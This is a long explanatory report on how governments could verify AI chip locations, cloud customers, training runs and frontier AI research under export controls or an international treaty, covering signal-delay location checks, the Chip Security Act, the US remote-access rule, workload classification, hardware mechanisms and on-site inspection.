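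The Megaspeed case is also the best recent example of what inspections can and cannot do. Nvidia checks some customers' sites after delivery, and when it could not carry out some of its checks on Megaspeed's shipments, it put the firm on a no-sale list in the summer of 2025. So a blocked inspection was informative even though nobody saw inside the building. But a seller can do little more than stop selling. The Commerce Department, which had been running its own investigation of Megaspeed, passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lau and colleagues record that Commerce did not add the firm to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it, until 23 November 2026.

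### Location verification by signal delay

*Location verification* would let an overseer check chips far more often than inspectors could visit them. Satellite navigation is unsuitable because its signals are too weak to penetrate a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. It works in five steps:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a secret cryptographic key. The overseer holds a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
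2. A trusted *landmark server*, whose own position the overseer knows, sends the chip a challenge. This is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which establishes which chip replied, and records the time the round trip took.
5. The overseer turns this time into a maximum distance.

The last step follows from the fact that no signal can outrun light, which travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. The signal covers the distance twice, so

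d ≤ v × t / 2

where d is the distance between server and chip, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and the equipment at both ends needs time to respond. All of these delays make a chip look more distant than it is. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near the server, while a slow reply does not show that it is far away.

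How fast a chip must reply depends on how far it is from the country being ruled out. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 2,000 kilometres from mainland China, so a chip that replies to a server there within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond. The landmarks must therefore be close to the data centres. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of 400 H100s. Researchers at IAPS also suggest that the necessary update to the chips' firmware (their built-in software) might cost less than $1 million. These estimates come from people who favour the idea, but a demonstration on H100s has already worked using servers from Google's ordinary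 cloud service.

The method suits export controls better than a treaty. An exporting government mainly wants to know that a chip is not in China, and an approximate location may be enough for that. Treaty inspectors would want to know which building the chip is in. Even a one-millisecond reply only places it within a 100-kilometre radius, an area about the size of Belgium, so inspectors would still need a registry and visits.

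A missing reply is harder to interpret than a reply, because chips that are switched off, in storage or disconnected from the network cannot respond, and most of them will be offline for legitimate reasons. Suppose 1 percent of a million chips are offline at any moment. The overseer then has 10,000 unresponsive chips to explain, as many as in a large smuggled cluster. The system needs rules about how long a chip may stay offline before its owner must account for it, and inspectors who can check in person.

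The check also relies on the chip's hardware staying intact. Someone with unlimited physical access to a machine can tamper with it in ways a remote user cannot, and a hostile state would have more skill and patience than a smuggler. Chips that have already disappeared may never receive the update, and a rule on American chips does not cover chips that Chinese companies design. A chip's location also does not show who is renting it from abroad, which is why the Commerce Department wrote a separate rule on remote access in November 2026.

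### What the United States requires in late 2026

The *Chip Security Act* would make location verification for advanced AI chips a legal requirement in the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a matching bill in the House of Representatives. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the bill would require chipmakers to track where their advanced AI chips are and to tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have obtained them. It would also order the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

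Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the bill would accept site inspections, sworn declarations from companies or signals from the chip as proof of location. A sworn declaration depends on the signer's honesty, so if most companies chose that option, the law would add little to existing paperwork. MIT Technology Review considers signalling the hardest option to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that it was also the cheapest.

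The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the full House's version of the defence bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's. By November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate version contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills, one giving Congress more say over chip exports and one pressing allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

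Leaders of both parties in the House then said they wanted chip restrictions in the final text. On 3 December, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress was still considering the measures, and this support did not guarantee that they would become law. A year earlier, Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers first, from the final defence bill after Huang met President Trump, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

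Nvidia has begun to require some tracking itself. Its tool, *Fleet Intelligence*, started as a service for data-centre operators to monitor temperature, power use and faults. Nvidia presented it as opt-in in December 2025. The operator installs a small program on each server. The program reports to an online portal, where the operator can see its chips grouped by physical or cloud location, according to Nvidia's technical description of May 2026. The tool can also use cryptography to confirm a chip's identity and integrity.

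On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's public testimony, Nvidia announced that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for neocloud providers outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The company says that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

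This goes further than a voluntary service, but it still covers few chips. A hundred thousand chips are about 0.5 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock (which includes other makers' chips). The new requirement does not mention American operators or foreign companies that run chips only for themselves. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia can also withdraw the rule because it is only company policy, which is an argument for a law.

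### The industry's objections

Chipmakers have argued that the technology is not ready. In July 2025 several trade bodies, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked Congress to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements and to review whether they were technically feasible before legislating. In March 2026 the association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Others doubt that the bill's deadline of 180 days after enactment is realistic, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

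Supporters reply that no redesign is needed. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia's own documents show that its processors already contain the necessary key, and an IAPS estimate says the work could take as little as six months. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that of course they could comply, though they "never put anything in writing". He co-sponsors the bill and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, so it is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November is stronger evidence, because the company can hardly claim that verifying chips' locations is impossible while requiring customers to use its own tool to do it. It could still say that the method has not been tested against a determined smuggler.

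Resellers worry more about delay. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a hub in Malaysia, said that honest customers who had passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He objected to the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, and said the American rules risked "vilifying an entire region". But he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. If regulators issued licences faster to buyers whose chips report their location, tracking could make trade easier for honest firms.

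The commercial objection is harder to answer. Foreign customers may not want hardware that reports to an American company or government, and they might turn to Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. Chinese officials have already questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain back doors. Nvidia replied that they contain neither back doors nor kill switches. Delay-based verification requires neither, leaves the data on the chip private, and does not reveal the chip's exact position. But a technical explanation from the supplier may not reassure suspicious customers.

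It is unclear how much business Nvidia could lose. The company said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero, so the customers at risk are mostly outside China. In the affected region, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips so that Malaysia can help prevent illegal re-exports. Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei was far behind in quality and scale, which limits how many buyers could switch soon.

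Foster's next proposal may make foreign buyers more suspicious. The Chip Security Act would reveal where a chip is but would provide no way to switch off one that had been diverted. Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. That would give the government a way to disable a stolen cluster that it can locate but cannot reach. It would also bring the system much closer to having a kill switch, and Nvidia has assured its customers that none exists.

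Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that location verification makes sense only while the American government wants to restrict China's access to chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. By May 2026 it had approved 880,000 chips for China, more than 25 times the rough estimate of 32,000 for the smuggling that the Financial Times traced. If the approved chips had shipped, a location check would only have shown that they were where the government had allowed them to go. Nvidia says it has since halted the H200 shipments.

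## Can an overseer tell what AI chips are being used for?

A registry and a location check can establish that 10,000 chips are in a particular data centre in Malaysia, but not whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a model that a treaty forbids, because the same hardware can do both. To find out, the overseer needs to learn who ordered the work, measure the machines, read records of the job or talk to somebody inside the building.

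The table runs from the least intrusive method to the most.

| Method | What goes in | What the overseer learns | Maturity in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer checks | Identity, ownership, declared purpose | Who is renting the chips | In use |
| Billing and usage records | Chips and hours for each account | The most compute a customer can have used | Providers already keep them |
| Power and network patterns | Measurements taken outside the chip | Whether a job looks like training or inference | Small tests with cooperative users |
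| Saved training records | Fingerprints of the weights, and the developer's log | Whether a declared training run really happened as described | Parts tested on small models |
| Mechanisms on the chip | Signed reports from the chip or a device attached to it | What ran, or that a limit held | Basic security features on sale, the rest mostly designs |
| Inspectors on site | Physical access, logs, interviews | Potentially almost everything | Familiar from arms control, but not in AI |

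### What a strict ban would have to detect

An overseer would face the hardest version of this problem under the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To help enforce the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and the approval rule above 10²², the treaty would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, open to monitoring by the treaty's own technical body. Chips count as one group if they share a site or are networked to work together, so an owner could not avoid the limit by dividing a cluster on paper.

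The hardware limit is much better at preventing violations of the outright ban than of the approval rule. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would need years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to pass 10²². Someone with a small cluster could therefore spend years doing work that requires approval without coming near the ban, and the treaty would depend on that person to ask for permission.

Monitoring the declared facilities would be difficult because most of the work inside them would be legal. The draft lets people keep using existing models, and serving a popular one takes many thousands of chips. Monitors would have to find a forbidden training run among legal jobs that use the same machines for as long and as intensively. The draft lists several ways to do this without settling on one: inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips,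 declarations by users, and rerunning declared jobs at a separate facility.

### Checking who the customer is

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and cloud providers already check new accounts against sanctions lists. A stricter know-your-customer rule for AI would require cloud providers to find out who owns each customer and, for large orders, what the chips are for. This would not require anyone to look at the customer's data, and the rule could exempt nearly all customers, because few rent hundreds of advanced chips at a time.

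Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers could act as intermediaries for regulators by keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. American regulators have started to use companies as intermediaries even inside China. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, licences to sell certain chips there require, among other conditions, that the recipient use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

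Customer checks miss much of the computing done by the largest AI developers, who own or control much of their hardware and don't need an independent provider to use it. A secret state project would also be unlikely to open an account with a provider. Even when a provider knows who a customer is, it learns little about what the chips are being used for, because a company with a clean record and a well-known owner can still train a forbidden model. Customer checks are therefore most useful to a government that objects to particular customers.

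### The American rule on remote access

The US interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in force since 19 November 2026, is the most ambitious customer check for AI chips so far. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. The rule grew out of this change in trade, because data centres in these countries could rent the chips to Chinese companies that were not allowed to buy them.

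**The computing limit.** The licence requirement starts when a foreign data centre gives the companies covered by the rule more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance. For one chip it is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of nearly 16,000. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length of the numbers keeps a manufacturer's choice of precision from distorting the comparison. The aggregate is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in the group. By the National Law Review's estimate, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or five of the large cabinets in which Nvidia sells them, would cross the limit, as would 758 H100s. The limit is less than half of what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January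 2025 would have let a customer buy each year without a licence, but it is 47 times MIRI's limit for unmonitored chips.

The American limit also differs from MIRI's ban in that it applies to the computing capacity available at one time, not the total used in a training run. Companies that together rented 750 H100s would stay below the American limit however long they kept them, but a cluster of that size could break MIRI's ban within weeks.

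The rule covers companies from China, Macau and 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Spreading the work over several sites does not avoid the limit if the sites operate as a single pool, even if they are connected only digitally. Going through a middleman does not avoid it either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites a passage in the preamble under which renting to a customer from another country can count as serving a covered company, if that customer trains models for the company or supplies models to it.

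Exporters must keep records of customer checks that show whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. The data centre therefore has to trace its customers' ownership, and the exporter has to know its customer's customers. If the exporter ships without resolving gaps in this information, the law presumes that it knew about a prohibited use. This reverses the usual incentive to avoid asking awkward questions, since an exporter who does not ask has no defence.

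The duty continues after the sale. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre later starts providing covered companies with more than the permitted amount, the change of use counts as a transfer that needs authorisation. This applies to whoever holds the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them, and overseas data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Operators that were already serving covered companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that those that fail to do so may "face future export restrictions".

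The bureau also claims much of this was already illegal. A 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and the bureau now reads this as covering any data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. On this reading, a site with 600 H100s that rented 400 to a Chinese company would break the older rule, though it would be under the new limit. A site with 10,000 that rented 800 to a Chinese company would exceed the new limit but comply with the older rule. The bureau says companies in violation should report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable" in its client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

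They are contestable partly because the bureau used to say otherwise. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale adds that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such services, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. Congress has not passed the bill. A court might therefore strike down part of the rule, and the bureau may still revise it after public comments close on 19 January 2027.

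The records required by the rule will show who rents large amounts of computing power abroad and who owns the renters. The American government will also receive a partial register of chips. Exporters normally need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but not if the recipient is an American company. In that case, National Law Review reports, the supplier must file a monthly list of the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its computing power and the quantity.

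None of this requires anyone to examine a workload, although two parts of the rule depend on what the workload is. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems if the computing is used only to rank, filter or suggest products and content, and not to generate anything new. This exemption depends on a report to the bureau. The rule also has provisions for customers who train models on behalf of a covered company. To identify them, a data centre would need either an honest answer from the customer or some way to recognise the job.

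### Bills and usage records

A provider knows how many chips each customer rented and for how long, because it charges for them. These figures set a ceiling on the size of any training run:

C ≤ n × t × s

where C is the compute used, n is the number of chips, t is the time in seconds and s is the top speed of each chip. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a customer must use an H100 for at least 278,000 chip-hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At a more realistic 40 percent of top speed, it would take about 694,000 chip-hours. Anyone whose bills add up to less than the lower figure cannot have broken the ban at that precision. (Some developers train on shorter numbers, which can double the speed and halve the figure.)

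An overseer could therefore use billing records to rule out nearly every university, hospital and start-up without learning anything about their work except its size. The records are much less useful for proving a violation, because a popular chatbot can run up as large a bill as a secret training run. A run that breaks the ban would also cost only about $1.7 million if an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, and thousands of companies could afford that.

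Someone also has to combine the billing records from different providers, since no provider sees what its customers rent elsewhere. A company that uses its own chips has no such records, and the nearest equivalent is an audited report on how it divides its compute, of the kind Lifland proposes. An overseer can compare that report with the number of chips in the building. If a company has 100,000 chips and its declared jobs account for 70,000 of them, it has to explain what the other 30,000 were doing.

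### Power and network patterns

Overseers could narrow down what chips are being used for through *workload classification*, which infers the kind of job from how the machines behave, without reading any data. It works because large training runs and inference make different demands on a data centre. Heim and colleagues argue that providers already hold most of the information needed, and that none of it is confidential.

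In a training run, thousands of chips work on one model. Each chip processes its own share of the data, and then all of them exchange results before any can begin the next step. This produces heavy traffic between the chips and a regular pattern in which they all compute and then pause at the same time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s, the data centre's power use could jump or fall by tens of megawatts when all the chips waited for one another.

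Inference normally looks different from training. Each copy of the model runs on a small group of chips that exchanges little data with other groups. Requests arrive from outside, peaking during customers' working hours and falling at night. Power meters on the racks and counters on the network cables could record these patterns without anyone opening a file.

Some experimental evidence suggests that an overseer could tell what a computer is running from its power use. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, measured the electricity use of a rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran standard scientific benchmarks. They could recognise particular programs from power use alone with up to 95 percent precision (the share of identifications that were correct) and recall (the share of cases found), even with other activity in the background. However, none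 of the programs involved AI training, and nobody was trying to disguise them.

Even with the same accuracy, a classifier's flag would not prove that a job is forbidden. Suppose that 10,000 large jobs are running and ten of them are forbidden. A classifier that correctly judges 95 percent of both forbidden and permitted jobs would find nine or ten of the forbidden ones, but it would also flag about 500 permitted ones. It could still be useful if the overseer has a second method for examining the flagged jobs, since there would be only about 510 to investigate instead of 10,000.

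The difference between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the computer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Producing the answers is inference, and it can take up much of the compute. From outside, part of such a run may look like a chatbot serving many users, except that few requests arrive from the internet. A monitor who saw this pattern would have reason to ask questions, though a company testing its own products might produce it too.

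An owner with something to hide can also alter the signals, though this usually slows the work somewhat. Honest operators also have reason to smooth out sudden swings in power, which strain the grid, so the absence of the rhythm proves little. The measurements must also be detailed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A monthly total would show whether the declared chips were busy, but not a rhythm that repeats every few seconds.

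### Training records checked afterwards

Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check a training run after it has finished, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from Google DeepMind). Most later schemes for verifying training build on the same idea, which has five steps:

1. From time to time, the chip's firmware takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and stores a *hash*, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the weights.
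2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intermediate points.
3. Inspectors choose a random sample of chips and read the stored fingerprints.
4. The developer has to match every fingerprint to a point in a declared transcript.
5. In a facility that both sides trust, the inspectors rerun short stretches of the transcript and check that the same weights come out.

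A fingerprint that matches no transcript points to an undeclared run. Once checked, a transcript shows how much compute its run used and whether the run followed the rules. The developer's model and data never have to leave the trusted facility.

Sampling makes the scheme practical, because a large training run leaves traces on every chip it uses. If a forbidden run used 1,000 of a company's 10,000 chips, inspectors who read 44 chips at random would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one from the run (1 − 0.9⁴⁴). The reruns can be small as well. Repeating one percent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take 100 H100s about three days.

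The last step is hard because two chips can round the same sum slightly differently, and over millions of steps the differences grow until the final weights no longer match. An inspector then cannot tell an honest discrepancy from a forged record. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) addressed this by having the trainer calculate more precisely than necessary, round the results and record the doubtful rounding decisions for the auditor. With this method they reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. The larger of their two models was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest models of recent years.

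Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested the other half of the problem, whether a developer could pass off a false training transcript. A model tends to fit data slightly too closely just after training on it, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* uses this to check whether particular data was used at the stated point in training. The checks caught a wide variety of forgeries, including every attack then known from earlier research on such proofs. The results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the attacks themselves, and a government with years to prepare might find others.

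The scheme would be much less effective without the first step, in which chips keep fingerprints. Developers could still prove that their declared runs were genuine, but inspectors would find no trace of undeclared runs on the chips. Somebody would have to write the firmware, install it on existing chips and make sure that the owners could not remove it.

### Mechanisms on the chip

A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a feature of a chip, or of a device attached to it, that helps enforce a rule or prove that the owner has followed it. Location verification is a simple example. More ambitious versions would report what the chip is being used for, or prevent some uses.

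Some of the technology an overseer would need is already on sale. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips can prove their identity and show that they are running approved firmware, which is called *attestation*. They also offer *confidential computing*, which encrypts a customer's work so that the data centre's staff cannot read it. Nvidia built these features to protect customers from other people, but under a treaty they would have to protect an overseer from the customer, who owns the building and can take the machine apart.

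Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, examined two mechanisms that would restrict chips without monitoring their use. Under *offline licensing*, a chip stops working, or slows down, unless its owner regularly renews its licence. This resembles the bill that Foster plans for 2027. With a *fixed set*, a chip can communicate at full speed only with a small group of others chosen in advance. Large training runs need fast connections between thousands of chips, whereas one copy of a model can run on a few dozen, so a fixed set would permit most inference and obstruct most training. The overseer could enforce this limit without learning anything about anybody's work. But the restriction would weaken if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

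*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most flexible design. A second, auditable processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would monitor the chip and check its activity against rules the parties had agreed on, such as a limit on the size of training runs. An inspector would receive a signed statement that the chip had complied, without ever seeing the model.

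Nobody has yet shown that such a device could withstand a determined state, and existing protections have already failed against much weaker opponents. In *TEE.fail* (2025), American academics led by Chuang and Seto, with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, extracted secret keys from widely used secure processors. With those keys, they could also undermine the protection that Nvidia offers for confidential work on its AI chips. Manufacturers generally do not promise to protect against someone with physical access to the machine. That is reasonable for a cloud service in a guarded building, but a treaty would need this protection because the state being monitored would control the building and its guards.

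Mechanisms that need a new chip design would also take years to develop and deploy, and millions of older chips would still lack them. Monitoring devices attached to existing machines would be available sooner, but someone would have to install one in every server that mattered and keep checking the seals for tampering.

### Inspectors on site

Human inspectors need the least new technology. They can count the chips, see how the owner has connected them, read the job logs and ask an engineer why 3,000 machines ran all weekend. Thousands of fast connections between chips suggest that the chips work together, since few companies would pay for those connections if the chips only served separate customers. Inspectors can also check that the other instruments are measuring the right cable, which no remote method can do.

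In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of MIRI assessed how feasible various verification methods were. They judged that many of the ideal technical solutions did not yet exist, but that greater access could often substitute for them. For instance, if no chip can report reliably on its own work, inspectors can watch a declared job run again in the data centre. On this view, an agreement could begin before the technical solutions are ready, if governments accept far more intrusion than they would need to later.

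An inspector who can read a frontier developer's logs may learn how it trains its models, and one who can reach the weights might steal a product worth billions. The United States and China would each have to admit officials they suspected of spying. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar fear with *managed access*, which lets a country cover sensitive equipment and switch off its computers as long as it makes a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. This is harder to apply in a data centre, because the inspectors have come to examine the computers. Later designs for structured transparency try to give inspectors the answer they need without revealing other information.

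An inspector's continuous presence also matters more at a data centre than at a chemical plant. Traces of a banned chemical can remain in a building for a long time, but a data centre can finish a forbidden job one day and serve ordinary customers the next. An inspector who visited once a year would find little unless the machines had kept trustworthy records between visits.

### Six layers of verification

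No single method is reliable enough, so most designs combine several. The most detailed is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, who consider how states could oversee AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. They describe six layers, which they regard as largely independent:

1. security features built into the chips
2. network taps, separate devices that record the traffic between machines
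3. analogue sensors, which measure physical signals such as power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. intelligence gathering

The first three layers overlap in what they detect but would fail for different reasons. A flaw in Nvidia's firmware would not affect a network tap from another manufacturer, and someone who falsified the traffic would still have to produce matching power readings. If each of the six layers detected only half of all violations, together they would detect 98 percent (1 − 0.5⁶) if they really were independent, so an overseer could manage with mediocre instruments.

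Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify an agreement in this way, but they caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. The evidence so far supports their view. Researchers have identified programs from a single rack's power use and exactly reproduced the training of small models, but each experiment tested one component under favourable conditions. A trial of the whole system would need a working data centre, a team free to cheat, and inspectors who did not know how the team would do it.

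When a site is secret, the layers are also less independent than the arithmetic assumes. Nobody can attach a tap or a sensor to a data centre they do not know about, and the owner of a hidden cluster would choose chips that report to no one. All three technical layers would then fail together. An overseer would be left with the three that depend on people, and its best source may be an engineer who is willing to talk. If each remaining layer still has a 50 percent chance of working, the probability of detection falls from 98 to 88 percent. Even that is probably too high, since a state that hides a data centre will also choose its staff carefully and watch them for disloyalty.

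## Can AI research be policed as well as hardware?

Better training methods let developers build more capable models within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as hardware. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they see three dangers in leaving it alone. Steady progress would eventually make dangerous training possible on home computers, which they think nobody should monitor. Progress also comes in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of seven. Finally, an approach quite different from today's neural networks might need little compute from the start.

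*Restricted research* means research that such a treaty would forbid. The draft lists better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training one model across scattered small clusters, and improvements to AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish this work. Related research would stay legal but monitored, and work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

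Each side would want to know that the other was obeying. Aaron Scher, the treaty's lead author, is the sole author of *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which lists 28 mechanisms for checking this, from rewards for whistleblowers to sting operations. In a talk ten months earlier, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), he called this kind of verification one of the plan's weak points and described his methods as "a kitchen sink approach".

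### How much hardware does a new idea need?

If AI research needed large clusters, monitoring chips would be enough to control it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested whether it does by studying two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 innovations the developers used in pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training), found the paper that introduced each one, and estimated how much computing its experiments took.

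About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible within roughly 10²¹ FLOP, the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, so this kind of work could continue. For example, the experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed could repeat in little more than a day.

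Barnett's figures are rough. Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the true totals were higher. But most of these researchers had no strong reason to economise, and they might have used less hardware under a limit. His table also has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations, and the sample excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The compute that researchers use to develop new ideas is also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, total compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the treaty allows for a whole training run. Barnett thinks limits at that level might slow progress. But part of the growth probably reflects the compute researchers had available rather than what they needed.

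Hardware limits make it harder for researchers to test ideas, more than to come up with them. Scher reports that many methods that work well in small experiments fail at larger scale, and that the benefit of some of the most important methods depends on scale. A secret group with 16 chips could therefore collect promising ideas without knowing which were worth a large training run. How much this would slow the group is not publicly known.

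### How many people would an overseer have to watch?

Scher and colleagues estimated the number of relevant people in several ways, and the answers differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

| Group | Rough size | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People critical to frontier models | Hundreds | Common belief in the field. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget |
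| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 2,708 names on the contributor lists of six models, plus an allowance for companies that publish no list |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Staff of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | Headcounts of ten companies, which add up to 896,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site and students of a popular online course |

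Scher's 2026 paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. This is a judgement about who matters, since a contributor list shows who worked on a model but omits others who could have, such as students and people who have left the field.

Two large governments could manage to monitor tens of thousands of people. If inspectors interviewed 50,000 people twice a year, and each pair of inspectors held one interview a day for 200 days, they would need 500 pairs. Covering the million hardware workers in the same way would take 10,000 pairs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a small population also makes secret recruitment easier to detect, because a government could not easily hire many top researchers without somebody noticing their absence. It also warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

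Scher estimates that a ban would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He reasons that most people and companies obey the law, that possible prison sentences and social stigma would deter others, and that investors would withdraw. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's worth of advances would take between 10 and 100 years. It would probably slow less, because researchers now duplicate much of one another's work, and because those who carried on would include the most determined and any whom a government had secretly supplied with chips.

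### From reading code to searching homes

Scher sorts his mechanisms by target. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations such as OpenAI, five for checking what declared chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Sorting the main ones by how much they intrude on a person groups them differently.

| What the overseer examines | Mechanisms | What the researcher experiences |
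| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and finished models | Chips that run only approved models, monitoring of chip factories, tests for unexplained gains in ability | Very little |
| Work | Automated code review, records open to inspectors, review of research plans and of papers before publication | Somebody else reads the work and can stop it |
| The workplace | Resident auditors, monitoring software, secured rooms | Observation throughout the working day |
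| What a person knows | Interviews, polygraphs | Questioning, perhaps by foreign officials |
| Private life | Intelligence gathering, search warrants, stings | Secret observation, deception or a search of the home |

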